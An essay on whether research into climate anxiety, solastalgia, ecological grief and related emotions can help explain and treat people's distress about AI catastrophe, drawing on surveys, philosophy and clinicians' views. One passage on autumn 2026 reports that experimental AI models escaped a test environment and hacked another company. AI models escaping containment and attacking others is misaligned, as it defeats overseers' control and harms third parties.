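# Climate anxiety research as a model for understanding distress about AI catastrophe

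## What climate anxiety and distress about AI catastrophe are

Climate anxiety is anxiety and related distress about climate change, including effects that have yet to arrive. Since about 2017 psychologists have studied, mainly in young people, how common it is, whether it moves people to act or wears them down, and what helps. By the autumn of 2026 therapists and commentators were comparing it with a newer fear, that advanced artificial intelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity. There is little direct research on that fear. Climate anxiety research is an obvious source of evidence because it concerns people who live with a possible catastrophe that none of them can stop alone. Whether its findings apply to AI depends on what the two kinds of distress have in common.

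### Climate anxiety, worry and impairment

The best-known definition of eco-anxiety, "a chronic fear of environmental doom", comes from a 2017 report by the American Psychological Association and ecoAmerica, an organisation that promotes climate leadership. The fear must be chronic, so one evening of worry after a documentary does not count. It can concern environmental problems other than climate change, such as disappearing insects or plastic in the sea. It must also be a fear of doom, so someone who dreads hotter summers and failed harvests but expects people to cope does not strictly qualify. The definition does not cover how severe the fear is or how it affects a person's life.

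Eco-anxiety is distress about environmental damage in general, and climate anxiety is the part of it that concerns climate change. Many writers ignore the difference. The American Psychiatric Association's (not the American Psychological Association's) *One third of Americans Worry About Climate Change* treats the two as one and describes a chronic "fear or worry" about the state of the environment. Far more people meet this definition because it includes worry and doesn't mention doom. The 2021 edition of the 2017 report, *Mental Health and Our Changing Climate* (Clayton, Manning and colleagues, 2021), gave climate anxiety more space, according to ecoAmerica (2021), but writers still don't agree on terms. *Conceptualizing Young People's Experiences of Climate Change Awareness* (2025), a review of research on young people, found 173 terms for those experiences in 93 articles, with definitions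 that vary and overlap.

Climate anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. The clinical psychologist David Austern explains in *The Barrage of Bad News About Climate Change Is Triggering 'Eco-Anxiety'* that the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the standard American list of mental disorders, has no entry for eco-anxiety, partly because its symptoms are so loosely defined. The word can mean anything from day-to-day concern about the fate of the world to a panic attack. Some people also use it for the fear that disaster victims feel after a flood or fire, and such a broad meaning makes the word not much use for identifying who needs help.

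It is better to distinguish between worry, distress and functional impairment. Worry is repeated concern about a threat. Distress is the painful feeling that may come with it, whether fear, grief or anger. Functional impairment means the distress interferes with sleep, study, work or relationships.

Suppose Inés, a twenty-year-old nursing student, tells a survey company that she is "extremely" worried about climate change. She follows the emissions figures, expects her home region to run short of water in her lifetime, and thinks about this most days. Sometimes the thought hurts, and a news item on drought can leave her low for an evening. She also sleeps seven hours a night, passes her exams, sees her friends, and spends Saturdays with a group that cleans up the local river. Her worry is at the top of the scale, her distress is somewhere in the middle, and her impairment is near zero. If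 a newspaper counted her among the "climate anxious", its readers would learn that she worries about the climate, but not whether the worry affects her health. The survey question also can't detect whether she gets worse, because "extremely" is the highest answer. She would still choose it if drought news began to keep her awake and she failed a placement.

Caroline Wiese was 18 when she went to see Dr. Doherty, a psychologist who specializes in climate distress. In a 2022 news report quoted in Climate Crocks' *The Age of Eco Anxiety* (2022), she says that reading climate data sent her into "multiday panic episodes" that interfered with her schoolwork. She wanted help with this impairment but did not ask Doherty to make her less concerned. She wanted to spend her life working on climate change, and the two of them worked on managing what she read so that she could keep doing so. "My goal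 is more to just be able to function," she told the reporter.

### What people distressed about AI catastrophe fear

AI doom distress is distress about the prospect that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. People fear that companies will build machines more capable than any human, that the machines will act in ways nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Some imagine that everyone, including their own children, will die, perhaps within ten years, while others imagine that people will survive but never again have a say in what happens to them.

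Distress about AI catastrophe differs from worry about losing a job to AI, about privacy, or about having to learn to use it, though one person can experience both. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher, had founded an organisation that works on AI and employment. One morning in September 2026, after dropping her children off at school, she read warnings from AI insiders that the technology could end humanity, and stopped in the street. Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian account of a CNN report, reports that she reacted as a mother and not as a policy expert, and that after years of professional concern about jobs, she felt for the first time a real fear of something outside her control.

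The distinction between worry and impairment also applies to distress about AI. Another mother in the same report, the writer Liz Black, describes the prospect as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind, which sounds like worry. A 32-year-old in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder thought about AI almost constantly for several days, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, which is much closer to impairment. Her fears weren't only about catastrophe, however. She had been reading forecasts of the end of the world, but had also learned that people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without consent. Jenny Matthews, a therapist who treats anxiety, makes the same distinction in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). She considers concern about AI reasonable, and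 says it is important to find out when it is "consuming day-to-day".

The vocabulary of climate anxiety does not carry over easily, because "AI anxiety" usually means something other than fear of catastrophe. CBS News opened its report with warnings of human extinction, but the two students it featured were concerned about privacy and society's reliance on AI, and Matthews's husband, also a therapist, pointed to the job market. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, thinks most distress about AI concerns more immediate things than a takeover by superior machines, according to the Washington Post, as relayed in Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026). In Boston 25 News' *Survey*, the therapy company Thriveworks reports that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. The company describes that anxiety as ranging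 from job security and privacy to climate change and existential dread, so the figure doesn't show how many of those people fear extinction.

Even the word "existential" does not reliably indicate distress about catastrophe. In the Infobae article, the psychiatrist Tracy Foose uses it for her terror on learning that companies sell digital doubles of anyone's face and voice. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, the existential question is about purpose, and the psychologist Elaine Ryan keeps hearing people ask what they have to offer that AI does not. The advice for existential dread in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* includes asking oneself what one will not outsource to AI. That may be a good question for someone whose work has begun to feel hollow, but it offers very little to someone who expects to die along with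 everyone else.

### The autumn of 2026

Fear of AI catastrophe reached a wide public within a few weeks. In the summer OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the probability of "something bad happening" is very low if companies build AI in the right way and very high if they do not. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold. It also called the belief that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry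 experts. By early October the sociologist Sherry Turkle had told the New York Times that she saw a "parallel" with depression over climate change.

The Week reports her view that in both cases people feel that things are "deeply amiss" but that action may be futile, and so the depression becomes diffuse. Asharq Al-Awsat has a longer version, in which she also mentions helplessness and a loss of control. This is an experienced observer's hypothesis about what causes the mood, and she offers no measurements to support it.

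Other comparisons are looser. The Hindustan Times commentary *The age of AI anxiety* compares fear of AI with eco-anxiety and the fear of nuclear war. A New York Times essay, reported in Romanian in Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, traces alarm about climate, Covid and AI to the same hollow feeling in the stomach at a sudden loss of control, and also finds that feeling in panics over birth rates, smartphones and 5G masts. If so many alarms share this feeling, it is not by itself a good reason to turn to climate research in particular. In a piece for Canada's community foundations, Alex Tveit and Norman Valdez compare young people's AI anxiety to climate anxiety at some length, but their examples are police facial recognition, biased algorithms and automation rather than AI catastrophe.

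### What one field can lend another

Researchers in one field can use measures, causal explanations and treatments from another. Each requires a different kind of similarity between what the two fields study, so only some of them may transfer.

A measure of climate anxiety can be adapted to distress about AI only if the two experiences have similar parts. Suppose a questionnaire contains the statement "Thinking about climate change makes it hard for me to concentrate", and a researcher replaces "climate change" with "AI". The new version works if distress about AI also disrupts concentration and respondents understand the statement as the researcher meant it. The causes of the distress can be quite different, but the wording is more likely to be a problem. A translator who has lost half her clients to a chatbot will agree with the statement, and will score the same as someone who lies awake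 worrying about extinction. The new questionnaire would have to name the catastrophe, whereas "climate change" was specific enough for the old one.

Suppose researchers establish that people with climate anxiety feel less helpless once they join a campaign. To expect the same of people distressed about AI, we would need to know why it happens. If the relief comes from being with like-minded people, a group of people who fear AI should help just as much. If it comes from seeing results, such as a coal plant closing, people who fear AI would need to see comparable results, and there may be none. Tveit and Valdez write that activism tends to reduce helplessness about the climate and, without explaining why, recommend on that basis that schools let students help draft rules for AI in class. Helping to draft rules might well calm a student who is uneasy about AI in class, but it is hard to see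 how it would help one who thinks AI is about to end the human race.

A treatment for climate anxiety can carry over to distress about AI if both respond to it, even where their causes differ. Another of Doherty's climate clients read the news compulsively at night, and practised asking herself whether she needed a tenth article about the climate summit. Matthews gives people anxious about AI nearly the same advice, to be mindful of how much they take in. The advice should carry over if compulsive reading sustains distress in much the same way whatever the subject, though two therapists recommending it is not evidence that it works in either case. Other treatments depend on how the therapist judges the threat. Caitlin Ecklund, a therapist in Portland, at first tried to soothe her climate clients or normalise their feelings, and came to think of those sessions as "misses". A therapist who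 reassures a client about AI is taking a position, knowingly or not, on how likely the catastrophe is.

Austern thinks eco-anxiety has largely the same symptoms as any other anxiety and differs only in its cause. If the cause doesn't affect how people cope, therapists could use general anxiety research to treat distress about AI catastrophe, and climate anxiety research would add little. The climate research is useful here only if people cope differently with a threat that is widely shared, lies partly in the future and can't be removed by anything they do on their own.

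### The kinds of study

Studies of climate anxiety differ widely in design. It helps to compare them on a single question, such as whether distress makes people protest.

- Conceptual work defines emotions, tells them apart and argues over when they are reasonable. It can show that fear and grief should have different effects on protest, but not that they do.
- A survey puts the same questions to many people, and with a sound sample it shows how common an answer is: how many feel distressed, how many have been on a march.
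- Questionnaire validation tests whether a set of questions measures what its designers intended, and does so consistently. It shows whether a "distress" score reflects distress or, say, a general tendency to worry.
- A cross-sectional study measures everyone once and relates the answers to one another. It can show that distressed people protest more, but not whether distress led them to the march or the speeches there distressed them.
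- A panel study measures the same people several times, and so shows which change came first. Something else, such as a hot summer, may still have caused both.
- In an experiment researchers assign people at random to different messages or treatments. A reliable difference afterwards shows that the message had an effect, at least on those people and for as long as anyone kept measuring.
- Interviews let people explain in their own words why they went or stayed at home. They can turn up reasons that no questionnaire asked about, but the numbers are too small to show how common those reasons are.

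A therapist's remark to a reporter that more clients now bring up AI does not fit under any of these headings. It covers only people who sought help, and leaves out those who are just as frightened but did not, as well as people like Inés, who are very worried but do not need a therapist.

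## Conceptual work: naming the emotions, from solastalgia to ecological grief

Climate anxiety is mostly about the future, but many people who live with environmental damage are grieving over losses they can already see. Others are angry about the damage or feel guilty for their part in it. Philosophers and psychologists have given these states separate names. Each concept depends on conditions such as whether the loss has begun and who caused it, and these determine whether it can also describe distress about AI.

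### Grief for a changed place

Solastalgia is the distress people feel when their home environment degrades while they still live there. In *‘Solastalgia’* (2005), the Australian environmental philosopher Glenn Albrecht recalls that residents of his region often rang him at work with their concerns. More and more of them were troubled by the scale of the damage in the Upper Hunter, a district of open-cut coal mines and power stations. They seemed homesick although they had not moved. Albrecht formed the word from "solace", "nostalgia" and *algos*, Greek for pain. According to *Homesickness at Home*, a review of Australian research, he coined it in 2003, after noticing that his own wellbeing had declined while he examined mining near his home.

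*Mapping the Solastalgia Literature* found that definitions of solastalgia tend to share three elements: the environment changes for the worse, the person values it as home, and the change harms the person. Albrecht and his colleagues studied Upper Hunter residents with interviews and a questionnaire, and concluded that the transformed landscape had directly triggered solastalgia. But the same residents had breathing problems, cancer and weight loss from mining, according to *Is the Concept of Solastalgia Meaningful to Pacific Communities*. These illnesses would be distressing in themselves, so it is hard to say how much of the residents' distress came from the changed landscape.

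Other writers have since broadened the term. *A Home Between Environmental Changes and Climatic Anxiety* includes political violence among the causes of solastalgia, and *A Changing Home*, a study of a German coal region, applies the term to social as well as physical environments. *A Changing Home* still distinguishes solastalgia from eco-anxiety and ecological grief by its tie to a particular place.

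The usual definition of ecological grief comes from Ashlee Cunsolo, who worked in Northern Canada, and Neville Ellis, who worked in the Australian Wheatbelt. In *Ecological grief as a mental health response to climate change-related loss* (2018) they call it a "natural and legitimate response". Their popular article, Discard Studies' *Hope and mourning in the Anthropocene* (2018), defines it as grief over "experienced or anticipated ecological losses", such as the loss of a species or a landscape that matters to someone. The concept covers three kinds of loss:

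- the physical loss of a species, ecosystem or landscape;
- the loss of environmental knowledge, and of an identity that depended on it;
- losses that people expect but have not yet suffered.

The Inuit of Rigolet, in Labrador, show why the loss of knowledge and identity needs its own category. A documentary about the community raises the question of what happens if the sea ice goes: "how can we be people of the sea ice?" A hunter who can no longer trust what he knows about the ice has lost something even if ice still forms every winter. Undark's *It's Time to Talk About Ecological Grief* (2019) reports that Cunsolo calls such mourning disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people don't openly acknowledge. Without that acknowledgement, outsiders may think that people who have lost an ecosystem are simply giving up, according to Utrecht University's *Understanding Ecological Grief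 and the Reality of Ecocide*.

*Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* places eco-anxiety before an environmental change, solastalgia during it and ecological grief after it. This is a useful first distinction, but the timing can overlap because ecological grief includes anticipated losses and can start as early as eco-anxiety.

### Anger, guilt and pre-traumatic stress

Eco-anger and eco-guilt are ordinary emotions directed at environmental harm, but their exact target matters. Panu Pihkala's *Toward a Taxonomy of Climate Emotions* (2022) reports that in a national survey of 2,070 Finns, 31% recognised climate anger in themselves. Many wrote that they were furious about timid climate policy, but several were furious that climate was publicly discussed at all. The 31% therefore includes people who want opposite things.

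Anger also differs from fear in that it makes people perceive less risk rather than more, according to earlier research cited in *Emotional reactions to climate change*, a study of four European countries. The study follows appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how someone judges an event. Two people may agree that a flood was terrible, but the one who thinks it could happen again will be afraid, while the one who thinks the council neglected the drains will be angry. A researcher who combines fear and anger into one measure of "negative emotion" may find no effect on perceived risk because the two effects cancel out.

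Guilt is about something a person has done or failed to do, while shame is about what the person is. In the Finnish survey, 24% recognised climate guilt and 18% climate shame, but 44% felt inadequate. People can feel inadequate without having done anything wrong, because they can't do as much as the problem requires. Some also feel guilt or shame on behalf of a group, and Pihkala discusses "species shame", or shame at belonging to a destructive species.

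Some psychologists describe climate anxiety as pre-traumatic stress, a reaction like post-traumatic stress but to an event that has not happened yet. Beattie (2025), in *Psychologists say climate anxiety is a form of pre-traumatic stress*, traces the idea to observations of climate scientists who were growing more angry, distressed and helpless. His main evidence concerns soldiers. In 2015 researchers reworded the diagnostic items for post-traumatic stress disorder to ask about the future, for instance about repeated, disturbing dreams of a stressful experience still to come. Danish soldiers awaiting deployment to Afghanistan had intrusive images of possible future events at the same level as post-traumatic reactions to past ones. Those with more pre-traumatic stress were also more likely to develop the disorder after they came home.

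This is good evidence that people can have trauma-like symptoms about the future. It is weaker evidence about climate anxiety, because the soldiers knew roughly when they would leave and what they would face. Beattie thinks their hypervigilance primed them to react more strongly later. It is also possible that some soldiers were prone to intrusive images all along.

### Pihkala's taxonomy

Pihkala wanted a list of climate emotions that would make it easier to notice which ones research had missed. He searched databases for "climate" together with emotion words, mostly taken from earlier surveys and Landmann's 2020 taxonomy of environmental emotions. He chose 14 main sources from a very large literature, each of which discussed at least five climate emotions with some empirical support. They included interviews with 70 Inuit in Labrador, a questionnaire for Lithuanian climate experts, and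 a survey of 10,000 young people.

Pihkala then compared his findings with Landmann's taxonomy and with general emotion theory. Landmann's taxonomy included hopelessness but left out hope, sadness and grief. Pihkala also added emotions that climate research had hardly studied but that seemed likely to matter. He included envy, for example, because someone might envy people who are better able to adapt to climate change, though he found no climate study of it.

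The result has about seventy entries in twelve groups. Eleven cover surprise, threat, sadness, strong anxiety, strong depression, guilt and shame, indignation, disgust, anger, envy, and hostility, and the twelfth covers the positive emotions. Solastalgia is in the sadness group, dread in the threat group, and the feeling of betrayal in the indignation group. Helplessness appears twice because Pihkala puts its milder form with threat and its stronger form with strong anxiety.

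Pihkala grouped the emotions partly by how close they seemed and partly to get a convenient number of subsections, so the twelve groups are not naturally distinct categories. He judged a full systematic review impossible at that stage, acknowledged that his selection was partly subjective, and warned that the list does not show how common any emotion is. The list is best used as a checklist. The Climate Mental Health Network turned it into the *Climate Emotions Wheel*, a diagram that helps people identify their feelings, which the Climate Psychiatry Alliance reproduces on its website. Ng, Ram and colleagues (2026) chose 11 emotions from the wheel and followed them over eight months in *Examining Climate Emotions That Accompany Personal Experiences Of Climate Change*.

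### What 173 terms do to comparison

*Conceptualizing Young People's Experiences of Climate Change Awareness*, the review that found 173 terms in 93 articles, also counted 52 coping strategies and 62 frameworks, models and theories. ChatGPT proposed a first grouping of all this material, three researchers reworked it, and 46 experts commented on the result. The 173 terms include behaviour such as activism, changes in sleep, and financial strain, so not all of them are names for feelings.

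Researchers also use the same word for different things, which is a bigger difficulty. "Eco-anxiety" appeared in 41 of the papers. One definition is "concern or worry about general ecological crises", while another covers difficult feelings about the ecological crisis in general, which would include grief and anger. None of the papers that reported "depression" defined it. If one study finds eco-anxiety in 60% of students and another finds it in 20%, readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether the students or the definitions differ.

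Researchers also use different words for much the same thing, so someone who searches for "climate worry" may miss relevant studies of "climate distress". Psychologists call the two errors together the jingle-jangle fallacy. The review's best example is a study in which the same 2,834 young Americans completed two questionnaires. Their climate distress was generally moderate to high, but their eco-anxiety was low. The reviewers looked at the questions and concluded that the eco-anxiety scale measures a more severe intrusion into daily life, a difference that isn't clear from the names.

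Most papers that listed several coping strategies were speculating about what might help, so we can't assume that all 52 strategies have evidence behind them. The most popular framework appeared in only five papers, and results accumulate slowly when so few researchers are testing the same theory.

### Which concepts fit distress about AI

Nobody designed these concepts for AI, but *Wind energy development in Norway* is a precedent for applying them to a technology. It used Pihkala's taxonomy to sort people's reactions to wind power. Many of the negative reactions were to changes in the local environment, however, so the study stayed fairly close to the taxonomy's original subject, and AI is a harder test.

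Solastalgia applies only to a place that has already changed. A school or workplace might qualify if the concept covers social environments and "home" can include somewhere a person spends most of the day. A teacher who loved her staffroom and still works there, but whose colleagues now each sit alone with a chatbot, has something like solastalgia. A translator whose craft has lost its value has not lost a place, so her case is closer to the ecological grief of people whose knowledge and identity no longer fit their surroundings, though only by analogy, since no ecosystem is involved. Neither concept describes fear of extinction, because extinction has not begun.

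Anticipatory grief and dread need only a forecast, so both can apply to AI catastrophe. A father who expects AI to kill everyone and mourns the adult his daughter will never become is grieving in advance. Fernandez Velasco and Richardson (2025), in *Ecological grief as a shared emotion*, argue that ecological grief is about possibilities lost through the loss of a place. The father's grief is also about lost possibilities, though not about a place. Dread is less specific than anticipatory grief. Pihkala cites research on climate sceptics that connects worry with specific objects and dread with larger, existential threats.

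Which emotion someone feels should also depend on how likely they think the catastrophe is. Ng and colleagues describe anxiety as a response to an uncertain future threat. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in ten is therefore more likely to be anxious than to grieve, while someone who considers it certain may already be grieving. The term "pre-traumatic stress" would fit either person if they had intrusive images or nightmares about the catastrophe, though it is less clear what the images would show, since nobody has seen one.

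To be angry, people need someone to blame, and AI companies are easy to identify. But as with climate, "anger" could describe both people angry at the companies and people angry at those raising the alarm.

Guilt about one's own conduct requires a personal contribution to the harm, and such contributions are less evenly shared for AI than for climate change. Almost everyone in a rich country burns fossil fuel. With AI, a researcher who makes the most advanced models more capable contributes directly to the danger, if there is one, while a subscriber contributes a small monthly fee and someone who has never used a chatbot may contribute nothing. That last person may still feel inadequate for not campaigning, but it would be a mistake to treat this as guilt over helping to build AI.

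A concept from climate research may describe distress about AI accurately and still be a poor guide to relieving it. *How Western Buddhist climate activists negotiate climate emotions* points out that guilt looks similar whatever its cause, but that ways of coping with climate emotions are closely tied to the climate crisis. Someone who feels guilty about flying can take the train, but it is not obvious what an AI researcher who feels guilty should do, short of resigning.

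### Sorting one student's distress

Suppose Marek, an illustration student, tells a college counsellor that he is "really anxious about AI". She asks what he means, and he says five things.

| What Marek says | Closest concept | What he is reacting to | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The studio used to be my favourite place. Now everyone just types prompts." | Solastalgia, loosely | A change in a place he still uses | Studio days without image generators |
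| "I've drawn since I was six. Who am I if nobody needs it?" | Grief for lost knowledge and identity | The falling value of his skill | Finding people who still want his drawings |
| "I don't think I'll live to be forty." | Dread or anticipatory grief | A forecast of catastrophe | Good reason to think the forecast wrong |
| "They say it could kill us all, and they build it anyway." | Anger, with a sense of betrayal | The conduct of AI companies | The companies stopping, or a government stopping them |
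| "And I pay them for it every month." | Guilt | His own small contribution | Cancelling his subscription |

If convincing evidence appeared that AI will not kill anyone, Marek might stop expecting to die young, but he would still miss the old studio and wonder what his drawing is for. If the college banned image generators, he might enjoy the studio again but be just as frightened at night. Cancelling his subscription could relieve his guilt without making him any safer.

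The sorting depends on definitions and on Marek's exact words, and some of his feelings probably occur together, as grief and guilt often do with climate change. His remark about not living to forty could express dread, if he has a vague sense that everything is about to end, or something closer to grief, if he is thinking of the children he had hoped to have. The counsellor would have to ask him which he meant.

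## The argument that eco-anxiety is reasonable and useful

Once the counsellor knows what Marek feels, she still has to decide whether to treat it as a problem. Many people who work on climate distress would advise her not to, because they regard such feelings as "adaptive". The word can mean that a fear matches a real threat, that it helps people act, or that it is not a disorder. Writers on eco-anxiety often shift between these meanings, although evidence for one may not support the others.

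### Practical anxiety

The most careful defence of eco-anxiety is *Eco-anxiety* (Kurth and Pihkala, 2022), by the philosopher Charlie Kurth and Pihkala, who also wrote the taxonomy of climate emotions. They point out that people use the term "eco-anxiety" for several kinds of anxiety. Some people feel existential anxiety when they take in the size of the threat. Others feel social anxiety, for instance about seeming preachy to their friends. Kurth and Pihkala defend only practical anxiety, the unease people feel when they face a new or difficult choice and don't know what to do.

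Their everyday example is someone whose mother needs medical care but has long said that she doesn't want to go into a home. Anxiety makes it harder to ignore how much the decision matters, and prompts the son or daughter to find out more before making it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People who face a hard choice and are unsure what to do tend to feel anxious.
2. The anxiety works as an alarm, and prompts them to gather information, reflect and reduce the risk.
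3. They want to get the choice right, and not merely to stop feeling bad, so they often decide better and follow through.
4. Climate change confronts people with many hard choices, such as whether to change profession or give up time with their family to campaign.
5. Anxiety about those choices can therefore help people respond well, if they feel it at the right time and to the right extent.

Most of the evidence that anxiety leads to inquiry comes from outside climate research. In one group of experiments, people read news stories that challenged their views on subjects such as immigration. Those who became anxious looked for more information and were more open-minded about it, while those who became angry looked for less and preferred sources likely to agree with them. In other experiments, anxiety was less effective as an alarm when people took anti-anxiety drugs or thought that caffeine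 was making them uneasy. This suggests that anxiety has to be unpleasant to be useful, so a treatment that removed the feeling completely might also remove the benefit.

The evidence is weaker for climate change. One survey found that people who were unsure about climate change worried more and supported environmental policies more than people who denied that it was happening or that humans caused it. Kurth and Pihkala take this as support for a link between uncertainty, anxiety and engagement. But people who are unsure also think climate change is more likely than deniers do, and that alone could explain both differences. It would help to know whether unsure people also worry more than people who are convinced.

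In another study, people looked at advertisements about the dangers of electronic waste. Those who felt more anxious said the advertisement made them think more, and they also liked its message better. A statistical model supported the idea that the anxiety caused the thinking, which then changed their attitude. However, the study compared people who happened to react more or less strongly, and they may have differed in other ways from the start.

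Another problem is that Kurth and Pihkala identify practical anxiety partly by its effect, which is to make people reflect and inquire. If anxiety that leads only to sleepless nights doesn't count as practical, it is unsurprising that practical anxiety turns out to be useful. They do establish that eco-anxiety *can* be useful, which is worth knowing because newspapers often call it paralysing. Surveys and panel studies are needed to find out how much of the anxiety people report is practical.

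Kurth and Pihkala accept that intense eco-anxiety can burn out activists and drive other people into apathy. They argue that these cases are not typical and that people can learn to manage the feeling, for instance by treating it as a helpful motivator or by relying on people they trust.

They also think that well-judged eco-anxiety reflects well on a person's character, whatever its effects. Someone who agonises over having a child because of climate change shows a sensitivity that a denier lacks. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, gives a reason to doubt that the anxiety itself deserves admiration. He imagines a person waiting to hear whether a loved one has survived surgery. Someone injects her with a drug that temporarily removes all her anxiety, but she cares as much as before and is no worse a person. A calm campaigner may likewise care about the climate as much as an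 anxious one.

### Clinicians who call it a sign of health

Caroline Hickman, a psychotherapist and researcher in Britain, told The Breaker that eco-anxiety is "a sign of mental health". She argues in *Understanding and coping with climate anxiety* that this is because we measure mental health by people's capacity to respond to external reality. Ice sheets are melting and seas are warming, so a person who feels threatened is responding to something real.

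Her reason doesn't quite support her conclusion. If noticing a threat is part of being healthy, anxious people are healthy in that respect but may be unwell in others. Caroline Wiese was responding to real climate data, but her panic episodes lasted for days. Resurgence's *An invitation into heartbreak* makes a stronger claim, that people who don't worry enough are the dysfunctional ones. That would be right only if everyone who grasps the danger felt anxious about it, and Fritz's drugged relative is a counterexample.

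Psychologist Thomas Doherty says in The Ethicalist's *How to Survive Climate Anxiety in 2026* that climate anxiety is a response to events in the world and not a disorder. In *4 ways to cope with eco-anxiety*, Hogg, O'Brien and Stanley also say it is not a mental health problem, and immediately call it rational. Both claims may be true of most people with climate anxiety, but neither implies the other.

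### Fitting, useful and not a disorder

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it matches its object. Fear fits danger, which Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, describes as a probability of harm to something of value. Menges and Altehenger argue in *The Value of Climate Despair* that even despair can be a fitting way of recognising how severe things are. An emotion is useful if it leads to better action. Whether it is a disorder depends mainly on whether the person can control it and carry on with daily life.

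Suppose engineers warn a town that the dam above it may fail in the spring. One resident believes them and is so frightened that she stops sleeping, can't decide where to go, and is still in town in April. Her fear fits the danger, but it doesn't help her, and she may need treatment.

A man in the next valley misreads the warning as being about his own dam, which is sound. He moves his valuables upstairs, so he loses nothing when a pipe bursts in June. His fear was useful although it was based on a false forecast. His neighbour makes the same mistake, feels uneasy for a minute whenever he drives past the dam, and then forgets about it. The neighbour has no disorder, but his fear doesn't fit the facts or help him.

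The two men in the safe valley might still have had good reason to be afraid, for example if a newspaper had printed the wrong name. *How to Feel About Climate Change?* (Mosquera and Jylhä, 2022) therefore separates fittingness from warrant. Fear is fitting only if the danger is real, but it is warranted if there appears to be danger. Fritz uses "fitting" more loosely, for emotions that match what a person's evidence suggests about the world. His sense is more practical for forecasts, because nobody can yet check whether they are right.

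Floods show that fear can disable people even when it fits the danger. Kurth and Pihkala's *Fear, Pathology, and Feelings of Agency* describes a mother of three children with special needs who was caught in the 2017 floods in New South Wales. The emergency service told her that her house would collapse and that nobody could come to help. Among residents affected by the floods, 45% later reported symptoms of probable post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 12% of unaffected residents.

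Kurth and Pihkala think fear is more likely to become pathological when people feel unable to do anything about the threat. They cite research on survivors of disasters, war and torture, in which fear and helplessness predicted post-traumatic stress and depression better than the objective severity of the harm did. They acknowledge that these studies are correlational. People who were already becoming ill may have felt, or remembered, more helplessness.

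### The risks of calling distress healthy or ill

People who need treatment may not seek it if they hear that their distress is healthy. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* calls eco-anxiety adaptive, but warns that severe and debilitating worry might lead to an anxiety disorder. The most likely one is generalised anxiety disorder, in which people worry uncontrollably about possible harm to themselves or those they love. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* likewise considers climate anxiety clinically significant when people struggle to control it.

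Hickman also tells anxious people that they need support, and recommends climate cafés, where people meet to talk about their feelings. That may be enough for someone who feels sad and alone, but probably not for a student who is failing her exams. It would be safer to tell the student that her fear makes sense and that she can still get help with it.

The opposite danger is that a diagnosis turns a political problem into a private one. At Davos in 2019, the climate activist Greta Thunberg told world leaders that she wanted them to panic. Later that year, Donald Trump advised her to work on her anger management, and Vladimir Putin said that adults should shield teenagers from extreme emotions. Mosquera and Jylhä suggest that such remarks may be meant to shift attention from political inaction to the critic's state of mind.

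Kurth and Pihkala also borrow the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's idea of affective injustice. People who suffer an injustice may have to choose between justified anger and calm that serves their interests, and having to choose is a further wrong. Kurth and Pihkala also think that labels like "delusional" and "irrational" weaken a person's sense that she can achieve anything, which would make her fear more likely to become pathological. The climate activist Tori Tsui, whose critics called her both, has written that the attacks severely damaged her mental health.

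These are good reasons not to use a diagnosis as an insult, but they don't justify withholding one from somebody who is ill. A doctor who diagnoses post-traumatic stress in a flood survivor isn't denying the flood or excusing those who failed to help. Similarly, a therapist can treat a client's panic about the climate while agreeing that governments should cut emissions.

Whether a fear is reasonable also depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. Defenders of eco-anxiety seldom have to argue at length that the danger is likely and serious, since warming has begun and scientists broadly agree on its cause. Making the same case for distress about AI catastrophe requires that argument, because experts disagree about whether the catastrophe is at all likely.

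### The same claims about AI doom distress

The clinical question is the easiest to apply to distress about AI, because a therapist can assess a client's functional impairment without having a view on how likely catastrophe is.

Practical anxiety is supposed to improve decisions, so its usefulness depends on having a decision to make. Unease might lead a computer science student with a job offer from an AI company to read the company's safety reports and talk to people who have resigned before deciding whether to accept. A retired bus driver who is just as frightened has less to decide, though he might think harder about how to vote.

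Philosophers disagree about whether the driver's fear can be fitting. Fritz reports that Kurth, in earlier work, counted anxiety as fitting only when a person has reason to assess the threat further and reduce their exposure to it. On that view, the driver's fear of AI might not be fitting, however likely the catastrophe. Fritz replies by imagining that he is watching a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding her in one eye, and that an unbreakable barrier prevents him from stopping her. If he watched with perfect calm, something would be wrong with his reaction, even though anxiety would achieve nothing. This seems right, and it means that the driver's fear could be fitting without being useful to him.

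It is harder to say how much fear would be fitting. Three colleagues who have read the same articles about AI might put the chance that it will kill everyone in their lifetimes at 1%, 10% and 50%. On Fritz's view, some anxiety would be fitting for all three. He thinks anxiety is fitting even at a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing one's most prized possessions and spending three months in solitary confinement, and the death of everyone is far worse.

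Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of deaths doesn't give a workable measure of how much fear is reasonable. With about eight billion people alive, the three colleagues' estimates of 1%, 10% and 50% come to 80 million, 800 million and four billion expected deaths. For a man waiting to hear whether his wife has survived an operation with even odds, the figure is half an expected death. If fear should grow in proportion, the colleague at 1% should be 160 million times as frightened as he is, which is impossible. If we cap the answer at the most fear a person can feel, all three colleagues reach the cap, and the formula no longer distinguishes 1% from 50%.

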